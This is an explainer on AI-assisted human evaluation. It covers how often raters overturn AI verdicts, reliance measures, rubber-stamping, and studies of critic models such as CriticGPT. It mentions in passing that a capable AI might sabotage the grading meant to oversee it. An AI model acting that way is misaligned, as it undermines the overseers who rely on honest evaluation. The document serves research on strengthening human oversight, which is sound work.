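# How often people overturn AI verdicts when AI helps them evaluate

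## How AI assistance enters human grading

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person sees an AI system's assessment of a piece of work before judging it. The work is usually also AI output, such as a Python function, a summary, a translation or an answer to a factual question. The person who gives the final judgment is the *rater*, and the AI that helps is the *assistant*. A *verdict* is an overall judgment, such as a label, a score or a choice between two answers. When the assistant offers a verdict, the rater can accept it or *overturn* it by settling on a different one. A rater can also *amend* the assistant's output by keeping part of it and deleting, editing or adding to the rest.

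### Why developers need human judgments

Developers collect human judgments to train and test their models. A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably behave as a useful assistant, and for most requests no program can check whether an answer is good. People could write good answers for the model to imitate, but writing them is slow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) also points out that such examples do not show how one response compares with another.

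The usual solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters prefer, and adjust the original model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. The method takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is typically faster and easier than writing one, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) notes.

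The reward model learns raters' mistakes along with their correct judgments. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but errors that most raters share do not. If raters regularly approve tidy code with a security hole in it, training pushes the model towards writing code like that.

Many developers also have one AI grade another, but people still label the examples that train these AI graders and check the results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, gives further reasons to keep people involved. AI abilities are uneven, so a system that is better than people on average can be worse on particular problems. Human values change, and an AI cannot work out what people want in a new situation without asking them. A sufficiently capable AI might also sabotage the grading.

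### One rater and one short answer

Suppose a rater has to grade ChatGPT's answer in an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024). A user wants a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but the function must not give anyone access to files outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code converts the path to its absolute form, uses Python's `startswith()` to check whether the result begins with `/safedir`, and refuses if it does not. The code is short and well commented, and it correctly handles the cases a reader would think of first, accepting `/safedir/report.txt` and rejecting `/etc/passwd`.

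It is also insecure in two ways. The test compares characters and ignores where a directory name ends, so `/safedir_private/keys.txt` passes because its first eight characters match. The conversion to absolute form also does not follow symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. A link inside `/safedir` can lead anywhere on the disk, but the function checks only the link's own name.

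Professional programmers make both mistakes. In July 2025, the public vulnerability database OSV published *CVE-2025-53110*, a record of the matching-prefix flaw in a file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers the symbolic-link flaw in the same server and lists its severity as "high".

A rater can easily approve this code, because nothing in it looks odd and even someone with years of Python experience may never have had to write a path check. OpenAI expects mistakes to become harder to spot, since more accurate models make subtler ones. Length also makes grading harder. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages, where even expert lawyers would need a very long time to grade a single draft. They add that a human overseer may have no way to assess a move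 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes how, in whole software projects, bugs get mixed up with the separate question of whether the program does what its user wanted.

### Scalable or amplified oversight

The proposal is to let AI help with the checking, which most researchers call *scalable oversight*. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a weaker but trusted judge evaluating a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust yet. Researchers at Google DeepMind prefer the term *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" can also mean grading a very large number of items, which is a different problem.

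Shah and colleagues want feedback as good as the rater would give if the rater understood every reason the AI had for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. In practice, they rely on the more modest idea that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. In the contract example, a second AI points to a few lines, and a lawyer can quickly decide whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. In the Python example, finding the flaw takes a particular kind of suspicion, but once someone has suggested the path `/safedir_private/keys.txt`, confirming the problem takes a minute.

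AI assistance can fail if the assistant misses the real flaw, or if it points to a false one and the rater cannot tell. The rater therefore still has to judge, and researchers need a way to test whether the help works on tasks the rater could not do alone. One such test is *sandwiching*, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) made the basis of a research programme. A non-expert tries to get reliable work out of a capable model, using only the oversight method being tested. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge the outcome. Researchers measure the method by the gap between what the non-expert achieved and what expert supervision would have achieved.

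### Five forms of help

The assistant can help by writing a *critique*, a list of claimed flaws. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's output, wrote one for the Python answer. The critique quotes the line with `startswith()`, describes the check as insecure, mentions both symbolic links and similarly named directories, and recommends `os.path.commonpath` or some more robust method. McAleese and colleagues placed such critiques in the rater's review form, where the rater could strike out comments, reword them or add new ones.

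A careful rater would have reason to do all three here. The function `commonpath` compares whole directory names, so it closes the gap that `/safedir_private` exploits. But it does nothing about symbolic links when applied to the same absolute paths. The published lines of code also raise a `FileAccessError`, which neither Python nor those lines define, and the published critique does not mention this. The critique also contains no score, so the rater must still decide whether the answer deserves two or four points out of seven.

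A *pre-filled verdict* also takes that step. The rater opens the form and finds "insecure" already selected, perhaps with a confidence figure next to it. Jain and colleagues displayed such verdicts with a warning that they could be wrong. To calculate the confidence figure, they ran the assistant 50 times on each item, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a version in which the assistant splits the task into smaller questions, fills in the ones on which its confidence is high, and leaves the others blank. The rater can edit anything. For the Python function, the smaller questions might be whether it returns a file, whether it rejects an outside path, and whether a similar directory name can bypass its check.

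The assistant can instead supply several *candidate answers with explanations*. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three, each with a short rationale, in shuffled order and without the assistant's confidence, so that raters could not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. One candidate for the Python answer might be "secure, because it checks the absolute path", and another "insecure, because similar names pass".

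The rater may instead get *evidence without a conclusion*. One of Jain and colleagues' displays showed only the assistant's search results and its quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. A rater of the Python function might receive the documentation for `startswith()`, the OSV record and a log that shows the function opening `/safedir_private/keys.txt`. This evidence is not fully neutral, because the assistant chose what to search for and which passages to quote, and a log like that one leaves the rater little to decide.

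Finally, in *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of the rater. A rater may be unable to check one AI's critique, so a second AI can criticise it. One side would argue that the function is insecure, and the other that it meets the request as written. Debate can run over many turns, though Jain and colleagues used only one, with two complete reports side by side. The method assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one, which Shah and colleagues treat as unsettled. According to Recchia and colleagues, it also works best when the rater has no prior leaning and does not know which side the model itself favours. Outside the laboratory, raters will often know or guess the model's answer, and people tend to favour information that confirms what they already believe.

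These forms differ in how much of a conclusion the assistant has reached before the rater looks and how much of it the rater sees, so the meaning of "overturning" also varies.

| Form of help | What the assistant has concluded | What overturning would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | That certain flaws exist; often no overall judgment | Strictly, there is no verdict to overturn; the rater can strike out claims or approve the work in spite of them |
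| Pre-filled verdict | The whole verdict, in plain view | Changing the label or score |
| Candidate answers | A ranking, which the designers may hide | Ending with something other than the assistant's favourite, perhaps without knowing it |
| Evidence alone | Possibly a verdict, but the rater does not see it | Disagreeing with a verdict that only the experimenters know |
| Debate | Two incompatible verdicts | Any decision rejects one side; it overturns the assistant only if that side was the assistant's own answer |

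A count of overturned verdicts from one form of AI help does not apply directly to another. A grader who changes a pre-filled label is rejecting a recommendation they can see, while one who reads a list of sources may disagree with the assistant without ever knowing it.

### Reference labels and planted errors

Researchers can count disagreements using only the human and AI verdicts, but to find out who was right they also need a *reference label*, the answer they treat as correct. Many papers call it the golden label or ground truth. Jain and colleagues used the majority view of three people specially trained in fact-checking. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets whose labels came from experts or curated answer keys and were at least 90 percent accurate.

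Label errors are especially damaging in studies of overturning, even when 90 percent of the labels are right. Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 yes-or-no items and is right on 900 of them, and one reference label in ten is wrong, at random. Then 90 of the assistant's 900 right verdicts will look wrong, along with 90 of its 100 wrong ones. Half of its apparent mistakes are therefore label errors, and raters lose marks for leaving those verdicts alone. With an assistant that is right on only 700 items, the share drops to about a fifth (70 of 340), so a more accurate assistant needs more accurate labels.

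Researchers can get around part of this with a *planted error*, a mistake they insert on purpose to see whether raters catch it. For the Python task, a programmer could start from a secure version and swap the proper check for `startswith()`. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert bugs into ChatGPT's code. The contractors described each bug as if they had just found it in review. To keep the bugs from being too obvious, they were also supposed to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Anyone who later grades a review of that code can check whether it caught the known bug.

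People choose planted errors to be hard, so these errors are not a fair sample of the mistakes that models make. Collections of natural errors are biased toward easier ones, because an earlier rater had to catch each error for it to be included. A planted bug shows only that the code has at least one flaw, so if a rater reports another, someone still has to check whether it is real.

Neither device helps much where competent people disagree. Two security engineers can agree that the path check is broken and still score the answer differently, because one thinks a broken check makes the function worthless and the other gives credit for the rest. People grading summaries and translations often disagree in the same way about tone or emphasis. Jain and colleagues suggest that moral questions may already lack any good source of reference labels, and they expect the shortage to spread as AI grading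 becomes hard to tell apart from expert grading. In such cases researchers can count how often raters overturn the assistant, but not how often the raters were right.

Anyone who gives raters an AI assistant needs to know how often the raters will overturn its verdicts, whether the verdicts they overturn are wrong, and where any gain in accuracy comes from. Suppose raters working alone are right on 70 items in 100 and the assistant is right on 85. Raters who copy the assistant without checking its work will gain 15 points. Raters who check its work, and use it to catch some of their own mistakes, might gain the same 15 points. But only the raters who check can correct any of the 15 items the assistant gets wrong.

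## What counts as overturning a verdict

A rater accepts a verdict if their final verdict matches the assistant's, whatever the reason, and overturns it if the two differ. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call these outcomes adhering and overriding. Amending is separate because it means changing the assistant's text. A rater can rewrite most of a critique and keep the grade, or change the grade without editing any comments.

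### Hard cases

If the assistant scores an answer 3 out of 5 and the rater settles on 4, the rater has strictly speaking overturned the verdict, though many people would treat a one-point difference as noise. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of AI scores for teaching videos, allows for noise by treating an AI score as correct if it is within one point of the reference label.

Counting a score as right when it is within one point of the reference label can make good corrections look like errors. If the reference label is 4, the assistant's 3 counts as right, and a rater who raises it to 4 counts as having overturned a right verdict. Treating the rater's one-point changes as acceptance creates a different problem. If the reference label is 5, the assistant's 3 is wrong and the rater's 4 is right, yet the rater counts as having accepted the assistant's verdict. It is safer to count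 every change as an overturn, and to report how large it was and whether it brought the score closer to the reference label. A one-point change can also matter a lot, for instance if a developer trains only on answers that score 4 or more.

Merging labels raises the same problem. Jain and colleagues let raters call a sentence "Accurate", "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Doesn't require attribution", but then counted every label except "Accurate" as "Inaccurate". A rater who replaces "Unsupported" with "Disputed" overturns the label on the five-way scale but accepts it on the two-way scale. Raters could also answer "Can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as incorrect. Someone who declines to judge has neither accepted nor overturned the verdict, so researchers should leave these answers out of the overturn rate and report them separately.

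A rater may also keep the label for a different reason than the assistant gave. Say the assistant marks the Python file function as insecure because of symbolic links. The rater thinks that objection is mistaken but notices that a similarly named directory gets past the check, and so leaves "insecure" in place. This counts as accepting the verdict, even though the rater rejected the assistant's whole argument. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes agreement with an AI's decision from agreement with its reasoning, and cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. Raters may therefore be most likely to miss bad reasons when the label is right. If developers train on the reasons as well as the label, they need a separate record of whether the rater endorsed the reasons.

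Finally, a rater might delete four of a critique's eight comments but leave its grade of two out of seven unchanged. That rater has accepted the verdict, despite amending the critique. The share of comments that raters delete is useful to know, but averaging it with the share of verdicts they overturn would be a mistake.

### Four entries for each item

A full record of one item has four entries: the rater's verdict before seeing the assistant's output, the assistant's verdict, the rater's final verdict and the reference label. Comparing the assistant's verdict with the final one shows whether the rater overturned it, and the reference label shows whether the rater was right to do so. Only the rater's first verdict can show whether the assistant changed the rater's judgment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes how researchers can also use the first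 verdict to work out how accurate the best possible combination of human and AI judgments would have been, and compare the actual result with it.

Most experiments on the subject collect a first verdict. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of them and found that 20 asked people to decide both before and after the AI's advice. When a first verdict is collected, yes-or-no items fall into eight groups. The counts below, for 200 items, are invented.

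| Rater's first verdict | Assistant's verdict | Final verdict | Outcome | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | accepted | 118 |
| right | right | wrong | overturned | 2 |
| wrong | right | right | accepted | 26 |
| wrong | right | wrong | overturned | 14 |
| right | wrong | right | overturned | 12 |
| right | wrong | wrong | accepted | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | right | overturned | 2 |
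| wrong | wrong | wrong | accepted | 14 |

The assistant was right on 160 items and wrong on 40. Raters overturned 16 of the right verdicts, so *c*, the share of right verdicts overturned, is 10 percent. They overturned 14 of the wrong verdicts, so *w*, the share of wrong verdicts overturned, is 35 percent. Perfect raters would have a *c* of zero and a *w* of 100 percent.

The overall overturn rate is 30 out of 200, or 15 percent, but that rate alone doesn't show whether people overturned the right verdicts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time, paired with people who accept two-thirds of its recommendations. Their final accuracy could range from 33.3 to 100 percent, depending on which recommendations they reject.

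The *shift towards the AI* is the rise in raters' agreement with the assistant's verdicts once they can see its output. In the table, first verdicts matched the assistant's on 136 items (68 percent) and final verdicts on 170 (85 percent), a shift of 17 points. Agreement rose from 75 to 90 percent when the assistant was right and from 40 to 65 percent when it was wrong, so the shift was larger when it was wrong.

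The proper comparison is with the *unassisted baseline*, the verdicts raters give on the same items without seeing the assistant's output. If the first verdicts can serve as this baseline, the raters went from 24 right answers to 14 on the 40 items where the assistant was wrong. Doing worse than the baseline on such items is *over-reliance*. Rejecting the assistant's verdict where it is right is *under-reliance*, which happened on 16 items.

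Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, all 26 accepted wrong verdicts would instead count as over-reliance, including the 14 where the rater had already made the same mistake alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that this lumps together people whom the AI led into an error and people who could not have solved the problem anyway.

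### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that use only the items on which the rater and the assistant initially disagree:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) takes the items where the rater was first wrong and the assistant right, and gives the share on which the rater ended up right. In the table it is 26 out of 40, or 65 percent.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) takes the items where the rater was first right and the assistant wrong, and gives the share on which the rater stayed right. In the table it is 12 out of 24, or 50 percent.

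The four rows in which the assistant confirms the rater's first verdict are excluded. If all three verdicts are the same, nobody can observe whether the rater relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues also doubt that "reliance" is the right word when a rater abandons a verdict that the assistant shared. This exclusion is also why RSR differs from *w*, which includes the 16 items where the rater and the assistant started with the same mistake.

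In a test of the measures, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a text classifier's verdict. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, although its usual accuracy was 86 percent. People who saw only the verdict had an RAIR of 29.6 percent and an RSR of 71.9 percent, compared with 38.9 and 69.5 percent for people who also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the classifier. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the change in RSR could easily have been due to chance.

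A high RSR is only impressive if RAIR is high too, because a rater who never changes their mind scores 100 percent on RSR and zero on RAIR. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR in their study as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the low RAIR makes this doubtful. Without highlights, people who disagreed with the classifier switched to its verdict 29.6 percent of the time when it was right and 28.1 percent of the time when it was wrong (100 minus the RSR of 71.9), so they mostly kept their own answer whatever the quality of the advice. With highlights, the gap grew to about eight points, which is at least weak evidence that people had begun to tell good advice from bad.

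Simpler measures can mislead in a similar way. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report a *switch fraction*, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. On items where the rater and the AI initially disagree, a low switch fraction means a high overturn rate, though it may look like a low one, because a rater who never switches overturns every verdict they disagreed with.

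### Does rare overturning mean rubber-stamping?

Organisations have legal reasons to care whether a human reviewer really reviews. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) describes rubber-stamping as formally taking part in a decision while doing little more than approving automated output. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation addresses decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further and requires that people effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The overturn rate is tempting evidence of real review because most review software already logs it.

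When raters overturn few AI verdicts, people usually infer that the raters do not check them, reasoning that raters who checked would have overturned more.

Whether a rate counts as low depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it is right on 98 items in 100, a perfect rater overturns two, so an overturn rate of 2 percent is compatible with flawless checking. It is equally compatible with two random clicks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of excessive acceptance that take the assistant's accuracy into account:

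- People accept more of its suggestions than it gets right.
- They accept its wrong suggestions more often than its right ones.
- They follow wrong suggestions that contradict their own right answers more often than they follow right suggestions that contradict their own wrong answers.

The raters in the invented table show only the first sign. They accepted 170 verdicts from an assistant that was right on 160, so they must have accepted at least ten wrong ones, and they actually accepted 26. But they accepted 90 percent of its right verdicts and 65 percent of its wrong ones. When they had first disagreed with it, they adopted its verdict 65 percent of the time when it was right and 50 percent when it was wrong. Calling that rubber-stamping would be unfair, even though they accepted too many verdicts.

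The next premise, that raters would have overturned more verdicts if they had checked, fails if they would have agreed anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from an item where the person's first decision matches the AI's advice. In the invented table, that rules out 136 of the 200 items. On the other 64, raters kept their own decision against the assistant's advice 26 times, or 41 percent, compared with an overall overturn rate of 15 percent. Easy items make the problem worse. If half the Python functions in a batch don't run, the rater and the assistant will both mark them as failing, and the overturn rate will drop without any change in how carefully anyone works.

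That leaves the items where the rater first disagreed with the verdict and then accepted it. Some of these raters will have *deferred*, meaning that they accepted the verdict without checking its grounds, while others will have checked and changed their minds for good reason. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They give the example of an AI that claims a maze has a way through and highlights a path. Someone who doubts the claim can quickly trace the path to the exit and become convinced without trusting the AI at all. But if the path runs through a wall, the claim could still be true, because the maze may have another way out.

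Most explanations in the studies that Fok and Weld collected give the reader nothing comparable to trace. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the classifier, but they do not let a reader tell whether the review is fake. People may still find such explanations persuasive. An overturn count does not distinguish raters who traced the path from raters who merely liked the highlighting.

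More detailed records can help separate them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tracked whether participants used the AI's explanation or the underlying evidence to decide. People who said they relied on the system more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43). Self-reported reliance was higher among participants who used the explanations more and lower among those who used the evidence more. These correlations do not show that opening the evidence makes people more sceptical, because sceptics may be more likely to open it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that organisations ask reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and audit a sample of agreements.

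Rubber-stamping becomes a serious possibility when raters accept right and wrong verdicts equally often (*c* equals *w*). Their decisions to accept then carry no information about whether the assistant is right. *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, an earlier conference version of Schoeffer and colleagues' work, notes that no one can expect such people to complement the AI, although blindly accepting more of its advice can still raise their accuracy.

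Accepting right and wrong verdicts at the same rate does not prove that raters were lazy. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which do not. A conscientious rater facing random errors in an unfamiliar subject might spend ten minutes on each item and still accept wrong verdicts as often as right ones. This is hardly better for the organisation than a hurried review, but more time would not fix it, as it might for a hurried rater, because this rater lacks the knowledge to spot the errors.

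Estimates of *w* are also imprecise when the sample is small. If the assistant makes ten mistakes in a batch and raters catch two, *w* is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. An accurate assistant makes *w* harder to measure because it produces few wrong verdicts.

A high overturn rate doesn't prove good checking either. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. One group followed them 4.5 percentage points less often than a comparison group, and the answers they substituted were right only about a quarter of the time. The group's accuracy fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2 percent. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends considering rejection and correction rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time spent and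 a review of individual cases.

Even when people make more correct decisions, *c* and *w* still have to be compared. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overturned 40.0 percent of an AI's wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. Explanations raised the overall share of cases in which people correctly followed or rejected the advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

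### What four study designs can show

Researchers can put assisted and unassisted raters in *separate groups*. Jain and colleagues did this with ten forms of assistance. No rater took part in more than one, and the studies in each round launched at the same time so that timing would not affect the comparison. Random assignment makes this the cleanest way to estimate the shift towards the AI and to test for over-reliance. But because each rater appears in only one group, researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the invented table, 38 verdicts moved towards the assistant and four moved away, but two separate groups would have shown only the net change of 34.

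In *a blind verdict followed by a second look*, each rater judges the item alone and then again with the assistant's output, so the study shows individual changes. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real workplaces never ask for an independent first verdict, and that people may anchor on their own first guess once they have committed to it. If people do anchor this way, such studies will find more overturning than would occur in a workplace where the AI's label is already on the form.

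A more basic difficulty is that, by the second verdict, the rater has both seen the assistant's output and had another look at the item. People catch mistakes on rereading, get used to the rating scale and change their minds about close calls. In a yes-or-no task, changing a wrong first verdict always gives the right one, so if the assistant was also right, RAIR counts the change as a correction due to the AI, even though the rater might have made it alone. Sorting items by whether the first verdict was right makes the distortion worse, because the wrong verdicts include many unlucky guesses and the right ones many lucky guesses. Someone who tossed a coin for both verdicts and never read the assistant's output would average 50 percent on both RAIR and RSR.

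This matters for the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Both groups in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment saw AI advice, one with highlights and one without, so the experiment could not show how many people would have switched without any advice. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study.

The solution is a control group that takes a second look without AI, with the same instructions and the same amount of time. If that group corrected 10 of 40 first verdicts similar to those in the invented example, the assistant would account for roughly 16 of the 26 corrections, and its effect would be 40 percentage points, compared with an RAIR of 65 percent. The instructions have to match because asking people to reconsider can itself suggest that something is wrong.

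With *editing of pre-filled output*, the rater starts from the assistant's label or critique and changes what seems wrong. This design is close to how many people will work with AI, and the edit history shows what they kept and struck out. With reference labels, researchers can calculate *c* and *w*. But the design records no first verdict, so researchers cannot distinguish deference from agreement that would have happened anyway. Raters may also leave a label alone to save effort, since keeping it takes no clicks and changing it may require a written justification. A separate unassisted group can supply a baseline, but researchers still cannot tell which raters the AI influenced.

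Researchers can add *planted errors* to any design in which raters see the assistant's output, by changing some of its verdicts, for example from "secure" to "insecure". McAleese and colleagues instead had contractors insert bugs into the work itself. Changing verdicts produces as many wrong ones as the researchers need, even if the assistant rarely errs. If they choose the items at random, the items with wrong verdicts are also as difficult, on average, as those with right ones. A gap between *c* and *w* then reflects the raters' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. With the assistant's own errors, the gap might instead arise because the assistant failed on the hardest items.

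The resulting *w* applies to the planted errors, and natural ones may be harder to catch. A flipped label often contradicts the rationale beside it, but when an assistant makes a mistake on its own, its rationale usually supports the wrong verdict. If there are many obvious planted errors, raters may also start to distrust the assistant and overturn more of its verdicts, including correct ones, than they would in their normal work.

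## What people keep, edit and strike from AI-written critiques

Most critiques contain no overall verdict, so researchers usually count the comments that raters keep, edit, strike out or add. Striking out a comment is the closest equivalent to overturning a verdict.

The counts depend heavily on what happens if the rater does nothing. In some studies the assistant's comments are already in the review, and the rater has to delete the bad ones. In others the comments are in a separate list, and the rater has to click on one to use it. An inattentive rater would keep every comment in the first kind of study and none in the second, so keep rates from the two kinds are not comparable.

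### Summaries with deliberate flaws

Before ChatGPT's release, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to find faults in short summaries, each of which answered a question about a longer passage (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Raters had to write down every fault they could think of. Half of them worked alone. The other half saw a separate list of up to eight comments from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each was, and could click to copy a comment into their review and then edit it.

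Raters with the list reported about 50 percent more faults than unassisted raters, mostly by copying from it. They edited only 15.3 percent of the comments they copied. They copied about as many comments as the unassisted raters wrote in total and wrote only about half as many of their own, so the list seems to have replaced part of their own search.

Raters didn't use most of the model's suggestions. In an earlier trial, they submitted 0.74 comments per summary without help, 1.06 when the model supplied four suggestions and 1.31 when it supplied eight. Even if they had copied all their comments from the model, they would have left at least six of the eight suggestions unused on average. Many suggestions were repetitive or trivial. In a related task, where raters marked each comment as helpful or unhelpful, all five comments on one summary concerned the misspelled word "principals". Three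 correctly proposed "principles", while the other two proposed adding an "l" and an "a".

Finding more faults helps only if the extra faults are real, so Saunders and colleagues had some raters write misleading summaries on purpose. Each summary had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. It could contradict a minor detail in the passage or leave out something important that was easy to overlook. The writer also recorded the comment that would expose the flaw. Later, the same writers checked whether other raters had found the flaw and whether each of their comments was valid.

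One question asked about the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. An honest summary mentioned "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading version changed the police service to judges. The unassisted rater complained only that the summary left out some duties. The assisted rater copied a model-written comment objecting to the sentence about judges. Both raters gave the misleading summary five points out of seven, so finding the planted flaw did not lead to a lower grade in this case.

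Across all the misleading summaries, raters who saw the model's comments found the intended flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for raters who didn't. Each figure has a standard error of about five points. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted raters' comments valid, against 73 percent of the unassisted raters', so the help hardly changed how reliable the comments were. But assisted raters submitted more comments, both valid and invalid. They averaged 0.96 valid comments per summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones instead of 0.23.

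Assisted raters still missed more than half of the planted flaws. The model's critiques presumably left out some of these, and raters may have passed over others that the critiques included. A better model would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Raters may also have missed flaws because Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

The comments also lowered grades. On summaries written by the model itself, assisted raters found at least one fault in 78 percent of cases and gave an average grade of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54 percent and 5.6 for unassisted raters. The lower grades may be more accurate, but the model had to criticize even perfect summaries, and raters who see a list of faults without a list of merits might give lower grades even when the summary doesn't deserve them.

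Saunders and colleagues had first tried a more direct test. Raters compared answers, and the combined judgment of five unassisted people served as the reference label. Human-written comments made raters significantly more accurate. The model's comments produced small improvements that could have been chance, and the researchers abandoned the task because detecting an effect took too much labelling.

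### CriticGPT's comments on code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues put comments from CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4, into the review form. The raters were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. They often kept CriticGPT's comments unchanged or struck them out, and less often reworded a comment or added a new one.

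The full critique of the `/safedir` function includes several comments that a rater might strike or tone down. After correctly criticizing the `startswith()` path check, CriticGPT objected that the function opens files only for reading and claimed that this could create vulnerabilities, although the user had never asked to write to files. It also warned that printing error messages could expose internal details, and concluded that all these issues must be fixed. McAleese and colleagues note that CriticGPT overstated the severity of everything except the path check.

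To test whether such editing improved the critiques, McAleese and colleagues had other contractors rate them without knowing who had written them. The raters saw four critiques of the same code at a time and judged whether each one missed a serious problem, invented a bug or included a nitpick. If the code contained a bug that contractors had inserted on purpose, the raters also saw a description of it, which made them agree more often. CriticGPT alone caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people alone did.

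The researchers also tested human-AI teams on a different set of naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had already caught. Raters who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more comprehensive critiques than raters who started from an empty form. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. This fits how they edited CriticGPT's comments. They rarely added their own, so most of the coverage came from CriticGPT, and they removed some of its mistakes by striking comments out. Their critiques still contained more invented bugs and nitpicks than critiques by people working alone.

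Shortening the critiques would also remove invented bugs, so having fewer of them does not by itself show that raters struck out the right comments. But McAleese and colleagues also had a program that could shorten critiques automatically. It generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picked one using a quality score plus an adjustable bonus for length. With a smaller bonus, the chosen critiques invented fewer bugs but also missed more real ones. The human-AI teams balanced the two better than CriticGPT did at any of the settings tried. Deleting comments at random would have removed real bugs along with invented ones, so the raters' deletions must have been at least somewhat selective.

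The editing made less difference to overall quality ratings. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to human ones 62.8 percent of the time, and the teams' critiques to human ones 60.4 percent. A gap that small could be chance. Surprisingly, removing invented bugs did not give the teams a clear lead.

In another experiment, comments from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help people reach the right verdict. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. One solution had passed its tests and the other had failed. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comments did not help because more computing effort went into finding the solutions than into critiquing them. They sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but generated only one critique for each solution,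 and the critic could not spot the bugs in the solutions they chose. They did not study in depth whether giving the critic more computing effort would have helped.

### Answers once rated "flawless"

McAleese and colleagues also used the critic to look for mistakes that earlier raters had missed. They generated critiques of a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly on subjects other than code, that one rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, another rater reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the rater said a flagged problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

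The difference between 6 and 24 percent doesn't establish that seeing a critique made raters four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 24 percent comes only from answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the description of the 6 percent check mentions no such filter. If the critic flagged answers with any accuracy, those answers were worse on average than the rest, and raters would have marked more of them down even without reading its comments.

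Suppose a second rater working alone would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, an unassisted rater would already mark down 24 percent of the flagged group. The critiques would then have been useful only for choosing which answers to send back for review. At the other extreme, if the flagged answers were no worse than the rest, an unassisted rater would mark down 6 percent of them, and reading the critiques would account for the other 18 percentage points.

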